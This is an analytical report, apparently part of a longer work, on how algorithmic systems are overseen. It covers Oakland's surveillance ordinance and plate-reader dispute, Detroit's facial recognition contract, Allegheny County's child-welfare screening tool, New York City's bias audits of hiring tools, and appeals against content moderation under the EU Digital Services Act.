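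To show that the tool worked, the police described five investigations in which a search had helped identify a suspect. These examples do not show how often other searches led officers to the wrong person. The police could audit a particular search, but the system did not keep statistics on who had viewed the data that Oakland shared with agencies elsewhere. The report came before the commission more than ten months after the end of the year it covered.

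The commission reviewed reports sooner in 2026. In April it took up the 2025 reports on CrimeTracer, the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors and two other police tools. Draft minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for July show that at its June meeting it made favourable recommendations on six more annual reports, all by five votes to none. In each case it found that the benefits outweighed the costs and that the city was safeguarding civil liberties. The minutes record no discussion of four of the six, including the reports on drones and on infrared cameras. They don't show anyone challenging a figure, though members may have read the reports closely beforehand.

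Commissioners did discuss the licence-plate reader report. They agreed that police could share plate data with the public works department and the City Attorney's Office for investigations of illegal dumping. They also asked the police to explain in the next annual report whether the new power had been effective. Although modest, this request gave the police a deadline for providing evidence about an outcome.

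Four weeks later, the commission's agenda included allegations that two intelligence-sharing networks had gained unauthorised access to the city's plate data, in breach of state law. The agenda does not establish that this happened. But the commission had just found, based on the department's own report, that civil liberties were safe, and it had no independent way to check who had accessed the data.

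### The dispute over Flock cameras

The plate data comes from cameras made by Flock Safety, a private company. The cameras photograph passing vehicles, and software reads the plates so police can search for them later. Oakland police logged about 638 million plate captures in 2025, according to an interview in the Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026). Each reading of a plate counts as one capture, so a regular commuter may account for hundreds. The figure is public because the ordinance requires an annual report.

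In autumn 2025 the police asked for a new contract with Flock and 40 more cameras, on top of the roughly 300 already in use. The commission rejected the proposal 4–2 in October, as Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported. Members were worried about data sharing and had doubts about the company, according to Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025). In November the council's public safety committee split 2–2. The full council approved a two-year contract 7–1 in December, according to KTVU's *Oakland approves contract with Flock Safety for license-plate cameras*.

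The commission's objection was therefore not binding. The ordinance required the council to consider it and make its own finding about benefits and costs, and the council reached the opposite conclusion. Residents who want more cameras could fairly defend this arrangement, because only the council is elected.

By late August 2026, however, the city still had not signed the contract. The council's vote had only authorised officials to sign it, so the additional cameras had not gone up. The Oakland Observer, a local news writer who follows council meetings, told the Oakland Review of Books that nobody seemed to know why the city had not signed. One theory was that it was waiting for the outcome of a lawsuit. The writer thought the police were probably still using the existing cameras under an agreement with the California Highway Patrol. There is no evidence that the commission's vote caused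 the delay.

### Withheld documents and missing staff

The commission gets most of its information from city departments. In September 2021 its chair, Brian Hofer, sued the city, the police department and the City Attorney's Office for failing to hand over documents he had requested two years earlier. The suit alleged that they had obstructed the commission's work, practically thwarting it (The Oaklandside, *Lauded as a national model*, 2021). It also alleged that police had let the FBI access licence-plate data (Government Technology, *Lawsuit Says Oakland, Calif., PD Ignores Surveillance Policy*).

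Hofer, the chair of the oversight commission, had to sue as an individual and as head of the non-profit Secure Justice to get records the commission wanted. He used the provision that lets anyone enforce the ordinance. The right to sue gives outsiders some power over an uncooperative department, but a lawsuit costs money and can take years, and the commission must meanwhile keep reviewing whatever the department sends.

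A lack of staff makes the problem worse. Pandey and Saxena point out that the volunteers had nobody working full-time to gather information from departments and hold them to account. The seats have also been hard to fill. Two of the nine were vacant in November 2025, and the July 2026 agenda lists only six commissioners. A meeting requires five, and exactly five attended in June.

In November 2025 Hofer, who was no longer on the commission, sued again. Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers* (2025) reports that he asked the court to stop the city from using plate readers, make it comply with public records law and require competitive bidding for surveillance products. He also accused the police of misleading the council by claiming that only one company could supply gunshot detection.

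The police say they have kept agencies outside California out of their Flock data since they began using the cameras in 2024, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate reader contract* (2025). The Oakland Observer says agencies both inside and outside the state have been able to view the data. A complete access log would probably settle the matter. Oakland's procedure is better than consultation, but it falls short of full verification because it relies on an annual report written by the department, which cannot resolve this disagreement.

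Nearby cities have had trouble with their own surveillance ordinances. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2025) complained that the police department's annual surveillance report had gone onto the city council's agenda without the board's input, or even advance notice. San Francisco voted in March 2024 to weaken its ordinance, according to the campaign group Oakland Privacy.

### Detroit: protest, a contract extension and a law

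In 2017, Detroit's police department signed a contract with DataWorks Plus for facial recognition software, without public input or a council vote. The department used the software with Project Green Light, a network of cameras that send live video from businesses to the police.

By 2020 a coalition of civil rights groups was fighting the contract at council hearings. On 29 September Tawana Petty, one of the organisers, told the council that Detroit was using racially biased technology against its Black residents while "predominately white cities" were banning it. The council extended the contract, and council member James Tate explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted "any and all tools" that might bring justice.

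The protests eventually led to Detroit's 2021 Community Input Over Government Surveillance ordinance, which requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city deploys new surveillance technology. But the ordinance lets police continue or expand surveillance without the usual approval in "exigent circumstances", meaning emergencies. Petty objected that the police would decide what counted as an emergency and that the council could approve repeated extensions in closed session.

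Oakland's ordinance also has an emergency exception, which likewise lets the police make the first judgement if they act in good faith. Pandey and Saxena note that organisers saw the clause as a way for the city to evade its own law. But Oakland's ordinance defines an emergency, limits how long the police can keep the equipment and requires a report to the commission afterwards. According to Petty, Detroit's ordinance has much looser limits, so an emergency exception there could more easily become routine.

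### Allegheny County: a consultation with professionals

Since August 2016, Allegheny County has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to score families for the risk of child maltreatment. When somebody reports a family to the child welfare hotline, staff see the score and decide whether to "screen in" the report, which means to investigate it. The county commissioned an ethical review and separate evaluations of how the tool was introduced and what effects it had, and described the process as a model of responsible AI governance.

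The county also said that it had made community engagement a priority and held six meetings about the project. But the stakeholders named in its process evaluation were mostly professionals: agency leaders, caseworkers and their supervisors, service providers, foundations and a family court judge. Advocacy groups also took part and may have spoken for families. Pandey and Saxena found no affected family listed as a participant in any of the county documents they read.

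Who attended matters because families and professionals may object to different things. Presenters at the meetings explained that the tool used only data the county already held, which addresses a privacy concern. Families who took part in separate research had a more basic objection, that the tool treated poverty as a sign of maltreatment. The ethical review judged the tool largely by its accuracy, saw little ethical case against "the most accurate predictive instrument", and did not address this objection. Accuracy doesn't resolve it. Poor families rely more on public services, so the county holds more records about them, and poverty may predict contact with the agency partly for that reason.

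The best evidence on race comes from an independent study by Cheng and colleagues (2022), which Pandey and Saxena cite. The score alone would have produced a 20 per cent disparity between Black and white children in how often the county screened in reports. Hotline workers reduced the disparity to 9 per cent by looking at each family's wider circumstances and allowing for the tool's limitations.

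This is a point in favour of human-in-the-loop review, which Green found unreliable in general. But a narrower gap in screen-in rates doesn't show that more decisions were right, since staff could have narrowed it by sparing families needless investigations or by missing children in danger. The improvement also depends on the workers' freedom to disagree with the score, and families would have no formal power to object if the county took that freedom away.

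### The legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena set out to explain why agencies keep consulting people and then deploy their systems largely unchanged. They call their explanation the "legibility trap". The idea comes from the political scientist James Scott, who argued that states make complicated societies manageable by reducing them to standard categories. On Pandey and Saxena's account, agencies do the same to public participation:

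1. An agency has to account for what it did, and can only account for what it has recorded.
2. It chooses the categories for those records in advance, for example the number of meetings or the themes of the comments.
3. The objections that would restrict it most do not fit the categories. A worry about data security is easy to log and answer, but a demand to abandon the whole system is not.

If this is right, keeping better records will not help, because the agency will only apply the same categories more thoroughly. A law that requires participation may not help either if officials can comply by documenting that people participated. Pandey and Saxena also argue that the process harms participants. Drawing on the philosopher Kelly Oliver, they say that people who repeatedly testify to an injustice and get no real answer lose some of their capacity to act politically. Their main evidence is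 Petty's remark, after years of campaigning, that she was "beyond exhausted".

They tested the argument on 22 documents, eight from Allegheny County and seven each from Detroit and Oakland. These included contracts, police policies, evaluations and ordinances, as well as material from community groups. The method, critical discourse analysis, treats the wording of a document as evidence of who holds power. For each document, the researchers asked:

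- Does it quote members of the public, paraphrase them, count them or leave them out?
- What words does it use for their contribution, such as "feedback" or "opposition"?
- How does it justify the agency's decision?
- Where does it put the public's views, in the main text or in an appendix?
- What had people said elsewhere that is missing from it?

In its published answers to common questions, Allegheny County reports, "Community engagement has been a priority for the County throughout the project," but that sentence doesn't include what anyone told the county. Oakland's ordinance makes participation a condition of approval, since the council may approve a technology only after considering the commission's recommendation.

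Pandey and Saxena use this comparison to derive four conditions that allowed Oakland to partly escape the trap. The table compares these conditions with the ordinance and the commission's record.

| Condition | What Oakland's law provides | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| A binding power to refuse, written into law before any consultation | No new surveillance technology without council approval | The power belongs to the council; the commission only recommends |
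| An oversight body independent of the agency | The commission is outside the police department | It relies on the police for evidence and has no full-time staff |
| The burden of proof is on the agency | Staff must justify the technology in an impact report | The test of benefits against costs has no measurable threshold |
| Accountability every year | An annual report and a new council finding | The department writes the report, sometimes without an audit |

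### How far the argument holds

Documents are good evidence of how an agency describes participation and whom it counts as the community. Anyone can check the finding about Allegheny County's stakeholders against the county's documents. The two researchers coded all 22 documents and settled their disagreements by discussion. They do not report how often they agreed, and they accept that deciding what is "missing" from a document takes judgement.

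The documents are much weaker evidence of the reasons for a decision. In Detroit, opponents told the council plainly that they wanted the contract to end, and the council voted to extend it. A simpler explanation than the legibility trap is that most members heard the objection and disagreed with it. Pandey and Saxena also rely on a report of that hearing by WDET, a local radio station, rather than an official transcript. The reporter may have left out any response council members gave to Petty's argument about race.

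The first of the four conditions needs rewording. Pandey and Saxena credit Oakland with a "binding no", but their documents predate the Flock vote, in which the council said yes after the commission had said no. The council's vote is the one that binds the city. The community has a right to advise before that vote and to sue afterwards, but both rights are considerably weaker than a right to refuse.

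Three cases also cannot show which of the conditions matter. Oakland has all four to some degree, so we can't tell whether it would have done as well with two. Its organised privacy campaigners, who had legal expertise, may explain both the strong law and whatever it achieved. Pandey and Saxena reply that they chose the cases to show variation, not to be representative. That is a fair defence of their claim that the trap can occur in different settings, but it doesn't establish their further claim that the four conditions are necessary. All three places are American and had organised opposition, and they acknowledge that they have not tested the argument where civil society is weaker.

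They say a single case would prove them wrong if a community helped design a public-sector AI system through a well-designed process and, without outside legal authority, gained genuine accountability over the system in use. They found no such case in the research they reviewed. The test is useful, but "genuine" needs to be defined in advance, or a defender of the theory could dismiss any example. One workable definition would be that the operator changed or stopped the system because of what affected people found, when no law required it to.

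Even a clear counterexample would refute only the claim that communities need legal authority. It would not show whether record-keeping filters out their objections. The 25 jurisdictions with CCOPS laws would allow a better test of both claims, because researchers could compare their procedures and reporting rules with how often an oversight body objected and what the city did next.

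## New York City's law on published bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It requires an independent auditor to test hiring software and employers to publish the results, in an attempt to avoid the weakness in Oakland, where the police write the reports that their overseers read. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023. In theory, applicants could use the audits to avoid employers whose software treated people like them badly, and those employers would then look for fairer software. But few employers have published an audit, and the law largely leaves them to decide whether they need one.

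### What employers must do

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to assess job applicants, or employees seeking promotion. The job must be at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions from the agency that enforces the law, describes three duties:

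1. Audit. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year. Auditors cannot work for the employer or the software vendor, have helped to build or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. The city does not approve auditors, and the employer or vendor chooses one.
2. Publication. The employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website or link to one. The summary includes the source of the data, the number of applicants and the results for each group.
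3. Notice. At least 10 business days before using the tool, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so, and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess.

According to the agency, the notice must explain how to request a reasonable accommodation under other laws. This may help a disabled applicant, but other applicants have no general right to a human reviewer. Some accounts of the law go further than the agency and describe a right to opt out, including the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

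An employer that breaks Local Law 144 faces a penalty of $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. But it can publish an audit showing that its software strongly favours one group and keep using the software, because the law requires no action on the results. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, including the city's own, which a separate body, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces. Illinois law is more direct. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that, since January 2026, employers there violate civil rights law if they use AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect.

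### Who decides whether a tool is covered

A tool is covered only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The agency's rules say that this happens when an employer does one of three things:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion that people or other evidence had reached.

Employers apply this test themselves, and nobody has to approve the result. Suppose two banks buy the same program for scoring CVs. The first ranks applicants mainly by score, so it needs an audit. The second says it gives the score the same weight as an interview and a writing test, so it doesn't need one. If the second bank's recruiters actually rely almost entirely on the score, applicants have no way of finding out.

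The test therefore depends on how people use the software, which only the employer can observe. Employers also benefit from saying that their recruiters are in charge, although Green's review gives good reason to doubt that people use this discretion well. *New Research*, Consumer Reports' account of a study it helped conduct, reports the researchers' proposal to define covered tools by their function. Any program that ranked applicants would then need an audit, however much weight the employer said it gave the ranking.

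### The impact ratio

Auditors must calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. They then compare each group with the most successful one:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a program screens 400 men and 300 women and sends 120 men and 63 women to an interview. The selection rates are 30 per cent for men and 21 per cent for women. The men's impact ratio is 1, because they have the highest selection rate, and the women's is 0.21 ÷ 0.30, or 0.70.

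Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the "four-fifths rule". The women's ratio in the example is 0.70, and nine more women would have had to go through for it to reach 0.8. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

The ratio expresses statistical parity, one of the measures that Lighthouse Reports applied in Amsterdam, as a fraction. It compares how often the tool picks people from each group but doesn't measure whether it picks the right ones. A program that chose applicants by lottery would score close to 1 for every large group. A program that picked the best men and a random selection of women at the same rate would also score close to 1, even though it would reject many good female candidates.

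The required categories leave out disability, age and pregnancy. Consumer Reports describes a case in which the federal employment regulator accused a tutoring company of using software to reject women over 55 and men over 60, and the company settled. An audit under Local Law 144 would not have compared older applicants with younger ones. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, which often excludes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

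Some tools give a score instead of selecting people. For these, the auditor counts the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score for everyone in the data. Few employers select everyone above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, both groups have a ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, the women's ratio for interviews is 0.04 ÷ 0.16, or 0.25, while the published audit still shows 1.

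### What the published audits contain

The fullest study of the audits is *Auditing the Audits*, which Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues presented at the 2025 FAccT conference on fairness and accountability. They searched for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits, as one report can cover several tools or jobs. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers or auditors also posted each new audit at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier results.

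At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits. All the low ratios involved race, or race and sex together; none came from comparing men with women overall. Warning signs were therefore common even among employers willing to publish. This doesn't mean that half of the tools discriminate, because an audit that divides applicants into many groups reports many ratios, and chance alone can produce a low one in a small group.

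The auditors often did not know who the applicants were. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and in several audits the missing applicants far outnumbered the rest. The city forbids auditors to guess, so they leave these people out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference the missing people could make. If *s* members of a group were selected out of *n* who applied, and *x* applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate lies between

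*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. Suppose that another 100 people in the earlier example had not stated their sex. The women's selection rate could be anywhere from 63 ÷ 400 to 163 ÷ 400. With the men's rate held at 30 per cent, the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from about 0.53 to 1.36. At the top of that range, women would be the most selected group instead of men.

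By this calculation, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, because the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

Other audits had little connection with real hiring. About 16 per cent of the reports used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records. The city sets no standard for such data, and one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so that audit did not test the hiring tool.

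Even an audit based on real records may draw mostly on data from other companies. Employers that use the same tool can pool their data, and an employer may rely on the pooled audit if it contributed some records or is using the tool for the first time. Audit reports that JetBlue, Pfizer and others posted for HireVue tools appeared to share some underlying results. Readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. An applicant to one company may therefore learn how the software treated applicants to another, which may have set a different passing score.

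### Why a missing audit proves little

An earlier study, Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), examined what an ordinary job seeker could find. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They also checked the employers' pages on two job sites. The researchers then verified the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask for corrections.

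| Employers | Number searched | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a job open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without one | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The sample came mainly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates or ranked among the top providers of internships, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The researchers also added employers from a pilot study that had looked for published audits, which probably raised the share with an audit. That share was still only 5 per cent. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send after somebody applies.

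Wright and colleagues point out that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one, so it does not follow that 95 per cent of the employers were breaking the law. They call this uncertainty "null compliance" and list seven possible explanations for a missing audit or notice, only some of which involve a breach.

| Possible explanation | Has the employer broken the law? |
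|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses one but has decided that the law does not cover it | Only if it has applied the test wrongly |
| It does not know about the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using a covered tool |
| It has an audit but has chosen not to publish it | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It published the audit or notice where few people would look | Perhaps; the audit summary must be "clear and conspicuous" |
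| It sends the notice by email or post | No, but this explains only a missing notice |

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may have been right, but nobody outside those companies could check. The researchers could not calculate a rate of non-compliance because they did not know how many of the 391 employers had a covered tool.

The audits that employers published looked better than those in the later study, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Part of the difference comes from how the two studies counted. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, about 30 in each, so the nine low ratios could have been spread across as many as nine reports. But employers with bad results also have a strong reason to keep them private. Several auditors said in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and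 then declined to post it.

Their lawyers may well have advised this. A penalty of $1,500 a day would come to $547,500 over a year, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would give the plaintiffs evidence. Connecticut's law on hiring tools, due to take effect in October 2027, gives employers a better reason to test. Cunningham and Witt explain that it lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, though it doesn't require audits. An employer could therefore benefit from testing, but applicants might never see the results.

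### Two complaints in two years

The city relies on complaints to find violations. An applicant can call 311, the city's general helpline, or use the agency's website. The agency asks for the name and type of the tool, details of the job, any notice the applicant received and an explanation of the suspected violation. An applicant who never received a notice will probably not know that a tool was used or what it was called. Wright and colleagues add that the law gives job seekers no right to sue over a violation, whereas anyone in Oakland can go to court to enforce the surveillance ordinance.

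In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The agency received two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026).

The Comptroller's staff tested the 311 helpline by calling with complaints of their own. DLA Piper reports that three-quarters of the calls never reached the agency. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that callers were often sent to other agencies, and that one was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Timko and Schmidt, who wrote it, work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement. When so many calls fail to reach the agency, a total of two complaints in two years is poor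 evidence that employers were obeying the law.

The Comptroller's staff also repeated one of the agency's reviews, which had found one problem among 32 companies. They identified at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt.

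News reports have turned the 17 potential violations into a share of companies. Harmalkar, in *CM Won Introduces AI Oversight Bill*, writes that there were potential problems in more than half of the 32 audits. But one company can have several violations, so fewer than 17 companies may be involved, and the agency has not confirmed any of the violations. The 32 companies also came from lists of employers that had already published audits. The comparison is therefore good evidence of how carefully the agency read those audits, but it doesn't cover employers that published nothing.

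The agency's staff had a formal workbook for enforcement and could ask the city's technology office for help, but used neither when they reviewed the 32 companies. Part of the explanation is a lack of money. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), the head of the agency told the city council that the agency had received no new resources for the law and was not expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination. She described its approach as "education-first".

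The agency agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions, staff training, better tracking of complaints and more use of the technology office. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. It said that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited, and that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence carries little weight, because the agency had declined to look for violations itself.

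### What changed in 2026

After the Comptroller's report, law firms and compliance companies warned employers to expect tougher enforcement. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide from RiskTemplate, predicted that the change would come in 2026. The agency's own publications do not support these predictions.

- The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still offered the 2023 rule and the 2023 answers in late August 2026. It still told readers that the agency "will begin enforcement" on 5 July 2023.
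- The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists the rules it plans to make or amend between July 2026 and June 2027. They deal with matters such as pedicabs, funeral prices and hidden fees. None concerns hiring tools.

The rules had therefore not changed by late August 2026, and the agency had announced no plan to change them. Enforcement is harder to judge from outside, because an agency can train staff or open an investigation without announcing it. That month, Cunningham and Witt still said only that enforcement could tighten if the agency carried out the recommendations.

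The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but does not amend Local Law 144. Council member Julie Won introduced a bill in May that would create an AI oversight office inside the agency, with an online portal for complaints. The bill was in committee in June, and the summary in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026) refers to consumer protection laws without mentioning hiring. Because the office would begin with complaints, it would help most with violations that applicants already know about.

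### Whether any hiring tool changed

There is some evidence that employers stopped using tools because of the law. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. In Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), employment lawyer Michael Schulman said that clients had given up AI processes they previously used. His account is second-hand and he named no employer or tool, but it is consistent with the company's answer.

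There is no sign in either case that an audit had found bias. These employers seem to have wanted to avoid the audit, so the law may have led employers to drop fair tools along with unfair ones. Some of Schulman's clients worried that they would now reach fewer candidates from under-represented groups, because the older methods, in finance for instance, were often alumni networks and word of mouth. Employers don't have to publish impact ratios for those methods. Amsterdam faced a similar problem when it dropped its model and returned to caseworkers whose decisions it knew to be biased.

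An employer that takes down its audit may still be using the tool. Columbia News Service reported that by September 2024 two companies had taken down audits they had posted. Wright and colleagues had earlier found one employer that withdrew a report containing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer may have stopped using the software in New York, or it may have been hiding an embarrassing result, but it did not reply when they asked.

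Neither study documents a vendor or employer correcting a tool because of an audit under Local Law 144. Such corrections may have happened privately, and the published reports would probably not reveal them. Gerchick and colleagues could match only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 with a successor from 2024. Without version numbers, they could not tell whether a ratio differed in the second year because the vendor had changed the software or because different people had applied.

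## Appeals against social media moderation under the EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, took full effect in February 2024. Under Article 21, people can take a dispute to an independent body if a platform removed their post or account, or left up a post they reported. This goes further than the explanation promised in the AI Act, because an outsider reconsiders the decision. Job applicants in New York have no such right when hiring software makes a decision about them. However, the independent body's ruling does not bind the platform, and at one of these bodies, platforms failed to hand over the disputed content in most of the cases it decided.

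### One photograph, from removal to restoration

Facebook removed a picture by a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes, even though blurring hid the nipples, as the rules of Facebook's owner, Meta, require. The DSA sets out what happens after a decision like this:

1. Statement of reasons. The platform must tell the user why it acted, whether automated means played a part and where to appeal. It also files an entry in the EU's public Transparency Database, which describes the decision but leaves out the post.
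2. Internal appeal. The user has six months to complain to the platform, which may not leave the complaint to software alone. The reviewer still works under the platform's own rulebook.
3. Outside review. The user picks any body that a national regulator has certified for that kind of dispute. The conditions in the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* include independence from the platforms and pay that does not depend on who wins.
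4. Response. The platform must deal with the body "in good faith", but may reject its ruling. The user can still go to court.

In December 2025 the photographer took the case to Appeals Centre Europe, a non-profit body in Dublin. The centre asks the platform for the disputed content, then checks whether the platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account. It decided that Meta had not followed its policies and recommended restoring the photograph for adults only. Meta did so in March 2026. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which describes the case, gives an average decision time of 65 days.

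Under this test, the centre largely accepts the platform's rules. It can find that Meta misapplied its nudity policy, but a user who thinks the policy itself is too strict will gain little from an appeal.

### How much of the moderation is automatic

There is no reliable official total for automated moderation, because platforms fill in the database differently. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) covers all 630 million statements of reasons that eight large platforms filed for the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91 per cent of its decisions as fully automated. X marked almost none, which the researchers find implausible because it acted on nearly all the moderated posts the day they appeared. Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, yet their transparency reports describe extensive automated moderation.

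TikTok alone reported about 154 million fully automated decisions in six months, so the automated share of everything the eight platforms filed is at least roughly a quarter. The real share is probably much higher. In *Trading nuance for scale?*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) analysed 439 million statements and concluded that platforms enforce the vast majority of their decisions automatically.

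By February 2026, users had appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' internal systems, and the platforms had reversed 30 per cent, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Kieran Maynard analysed the platforms' official reports for the second half of 2025 and, on a personal blog, reported a higher reversal rate of 39 per cent of 45.3 million complaints. That figure includes partial reversals and excludes Google Search, which logged 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose their outcomes.

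The Commission's 30 per cent figure is a poor guide to the chances of people who want a post taken down, who may succeed much less often. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, reported illegal posts to large platforms and complained when they refused to act. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a question to the Commission from a member of the European Parliament, cites the results from HateAid's *Rights Without Reach* (2025). The internal complaints succeeded in 24 per cent of cases in 2024 but only 7.2 per cent in 2025. HateAid chose the posts, so its results may not be typical.

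### What the Appeals Centre's 59 per cent leaves out

The outside bodies handle a tiny fraction of these disputes. Appeals Centre Europe received just over 24,000 between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 fell within its remit and contained enough information to proceed. It issued 10,285 decisions:

- In 1,714 cases it reviewed the content and overturned the platform's decision.
- In 1,193 cases it reviewed the content and upheld the platform's decision.
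- In 7,378 cases the platform did not send the content, so the centre ruled for the user without seeing it. It calls these default decisions.

The centre disagreed with platforms in 59 per cent of the cases it reviewed. This is its headline figure, but the percentage is very different with other denominators.

| What the figure measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Platform overturned, as a share of reviewed cases | 1,714 ÷ 2,907 | 59% |
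| User won, by review or by default, as a share of all decisions | 9,092 ÷ 10,285 | 88% |
| Platform overturned after review, as a share of all decisions | 1,714 ÷ 10,285 | 17% |

The centre counted differently in its first report, which covered November 2024 to August 2025. More than three-quarters of its decisions overturned the platforms, including default decisions, according to the announcement preserved in TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. The newer figure is fairer, because a default decision is not evidence that the platform misjudged a post, but it leaves out 72 per cent of the centre's decisions. If the platforms had sent all the missing content, the centre might have overturned anywhere from 17 to 88 per cent of their decisions. Gerchick and colleagues applied the same worst-case reasoning to New York job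 applicants of unknown race or sex.

The missing cases also differ from the reviewed ones. When the platform sends nothing, the centre can follow the user's link to a disputed post that is still online, but it has no such alternative for a suspended account.

| Type of dispute | Decisions | Reviewed | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform left a post up | More than 3,200 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
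| Platform removed a post | Nearly 1,800 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform suspended an account (total includes a few pages and groups) | About 5,300 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Suspensions make up about half of all the decisions but only about one in twenty of the reviewed ones, and the centre sided with the platforms most often on suspensions. If the rate for each type had held for all decisions of that type, the overall rate would have been about 47 per cent. This estimate is rough because so few suspensions reached a review and the platforms determined which ones did.

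Posts reported as hate speech account for almost half of the reviewed cases, and the centre overturned 70 per cent of the decisions to leave them up. For posts reported as misinformation, it overturned 31 per cent. The 59 per cent overturn rate therefore depends heavily on which disputes people submitted. Three campaigning organisations submitted more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

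A platform can have a low error rate even when half of its contested decisions are overturned, because users with a good case are more likely to appeal. For example, a platform that removes a million posts with a 2 per cent error rate makes 20,000 wrongful removals. If 30 per cent of the wronged users appeal and only 0.5 per cent of the others do, the platform receives 6,000 justified appeals and 4,900 unjustified ones. A perfect reviewer would then overturn 55 per cent of the contested decisions.

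The overturn rate can also change even if moderation stays the same. If twice as many people with weak cases appealed, the rate would fall to 38 per cent.

Cases that reach an outside body are probably even less representative, since many users have already lost an internal appeal and some complainants are organisations that collect clear examples. The same caution applies to the Commission's figure for the first half of 2025, when outside bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed, among more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It also applies to comparisons between platforms. The centre overturned 83 per cent of TikTok's decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech, and 58 per cent of YouTube's. TikTok may be worse at finding hate speech, or the people who reported TikTok videos may have picked more obvious examples.

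### What appeals can prove

An overturn rate is a poor estimate of a platform's error rate, but successful appeals can establish a minimum for it. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) works out the conditions under which they do. The paper is purely theoretical, and all three authors work at Meta.

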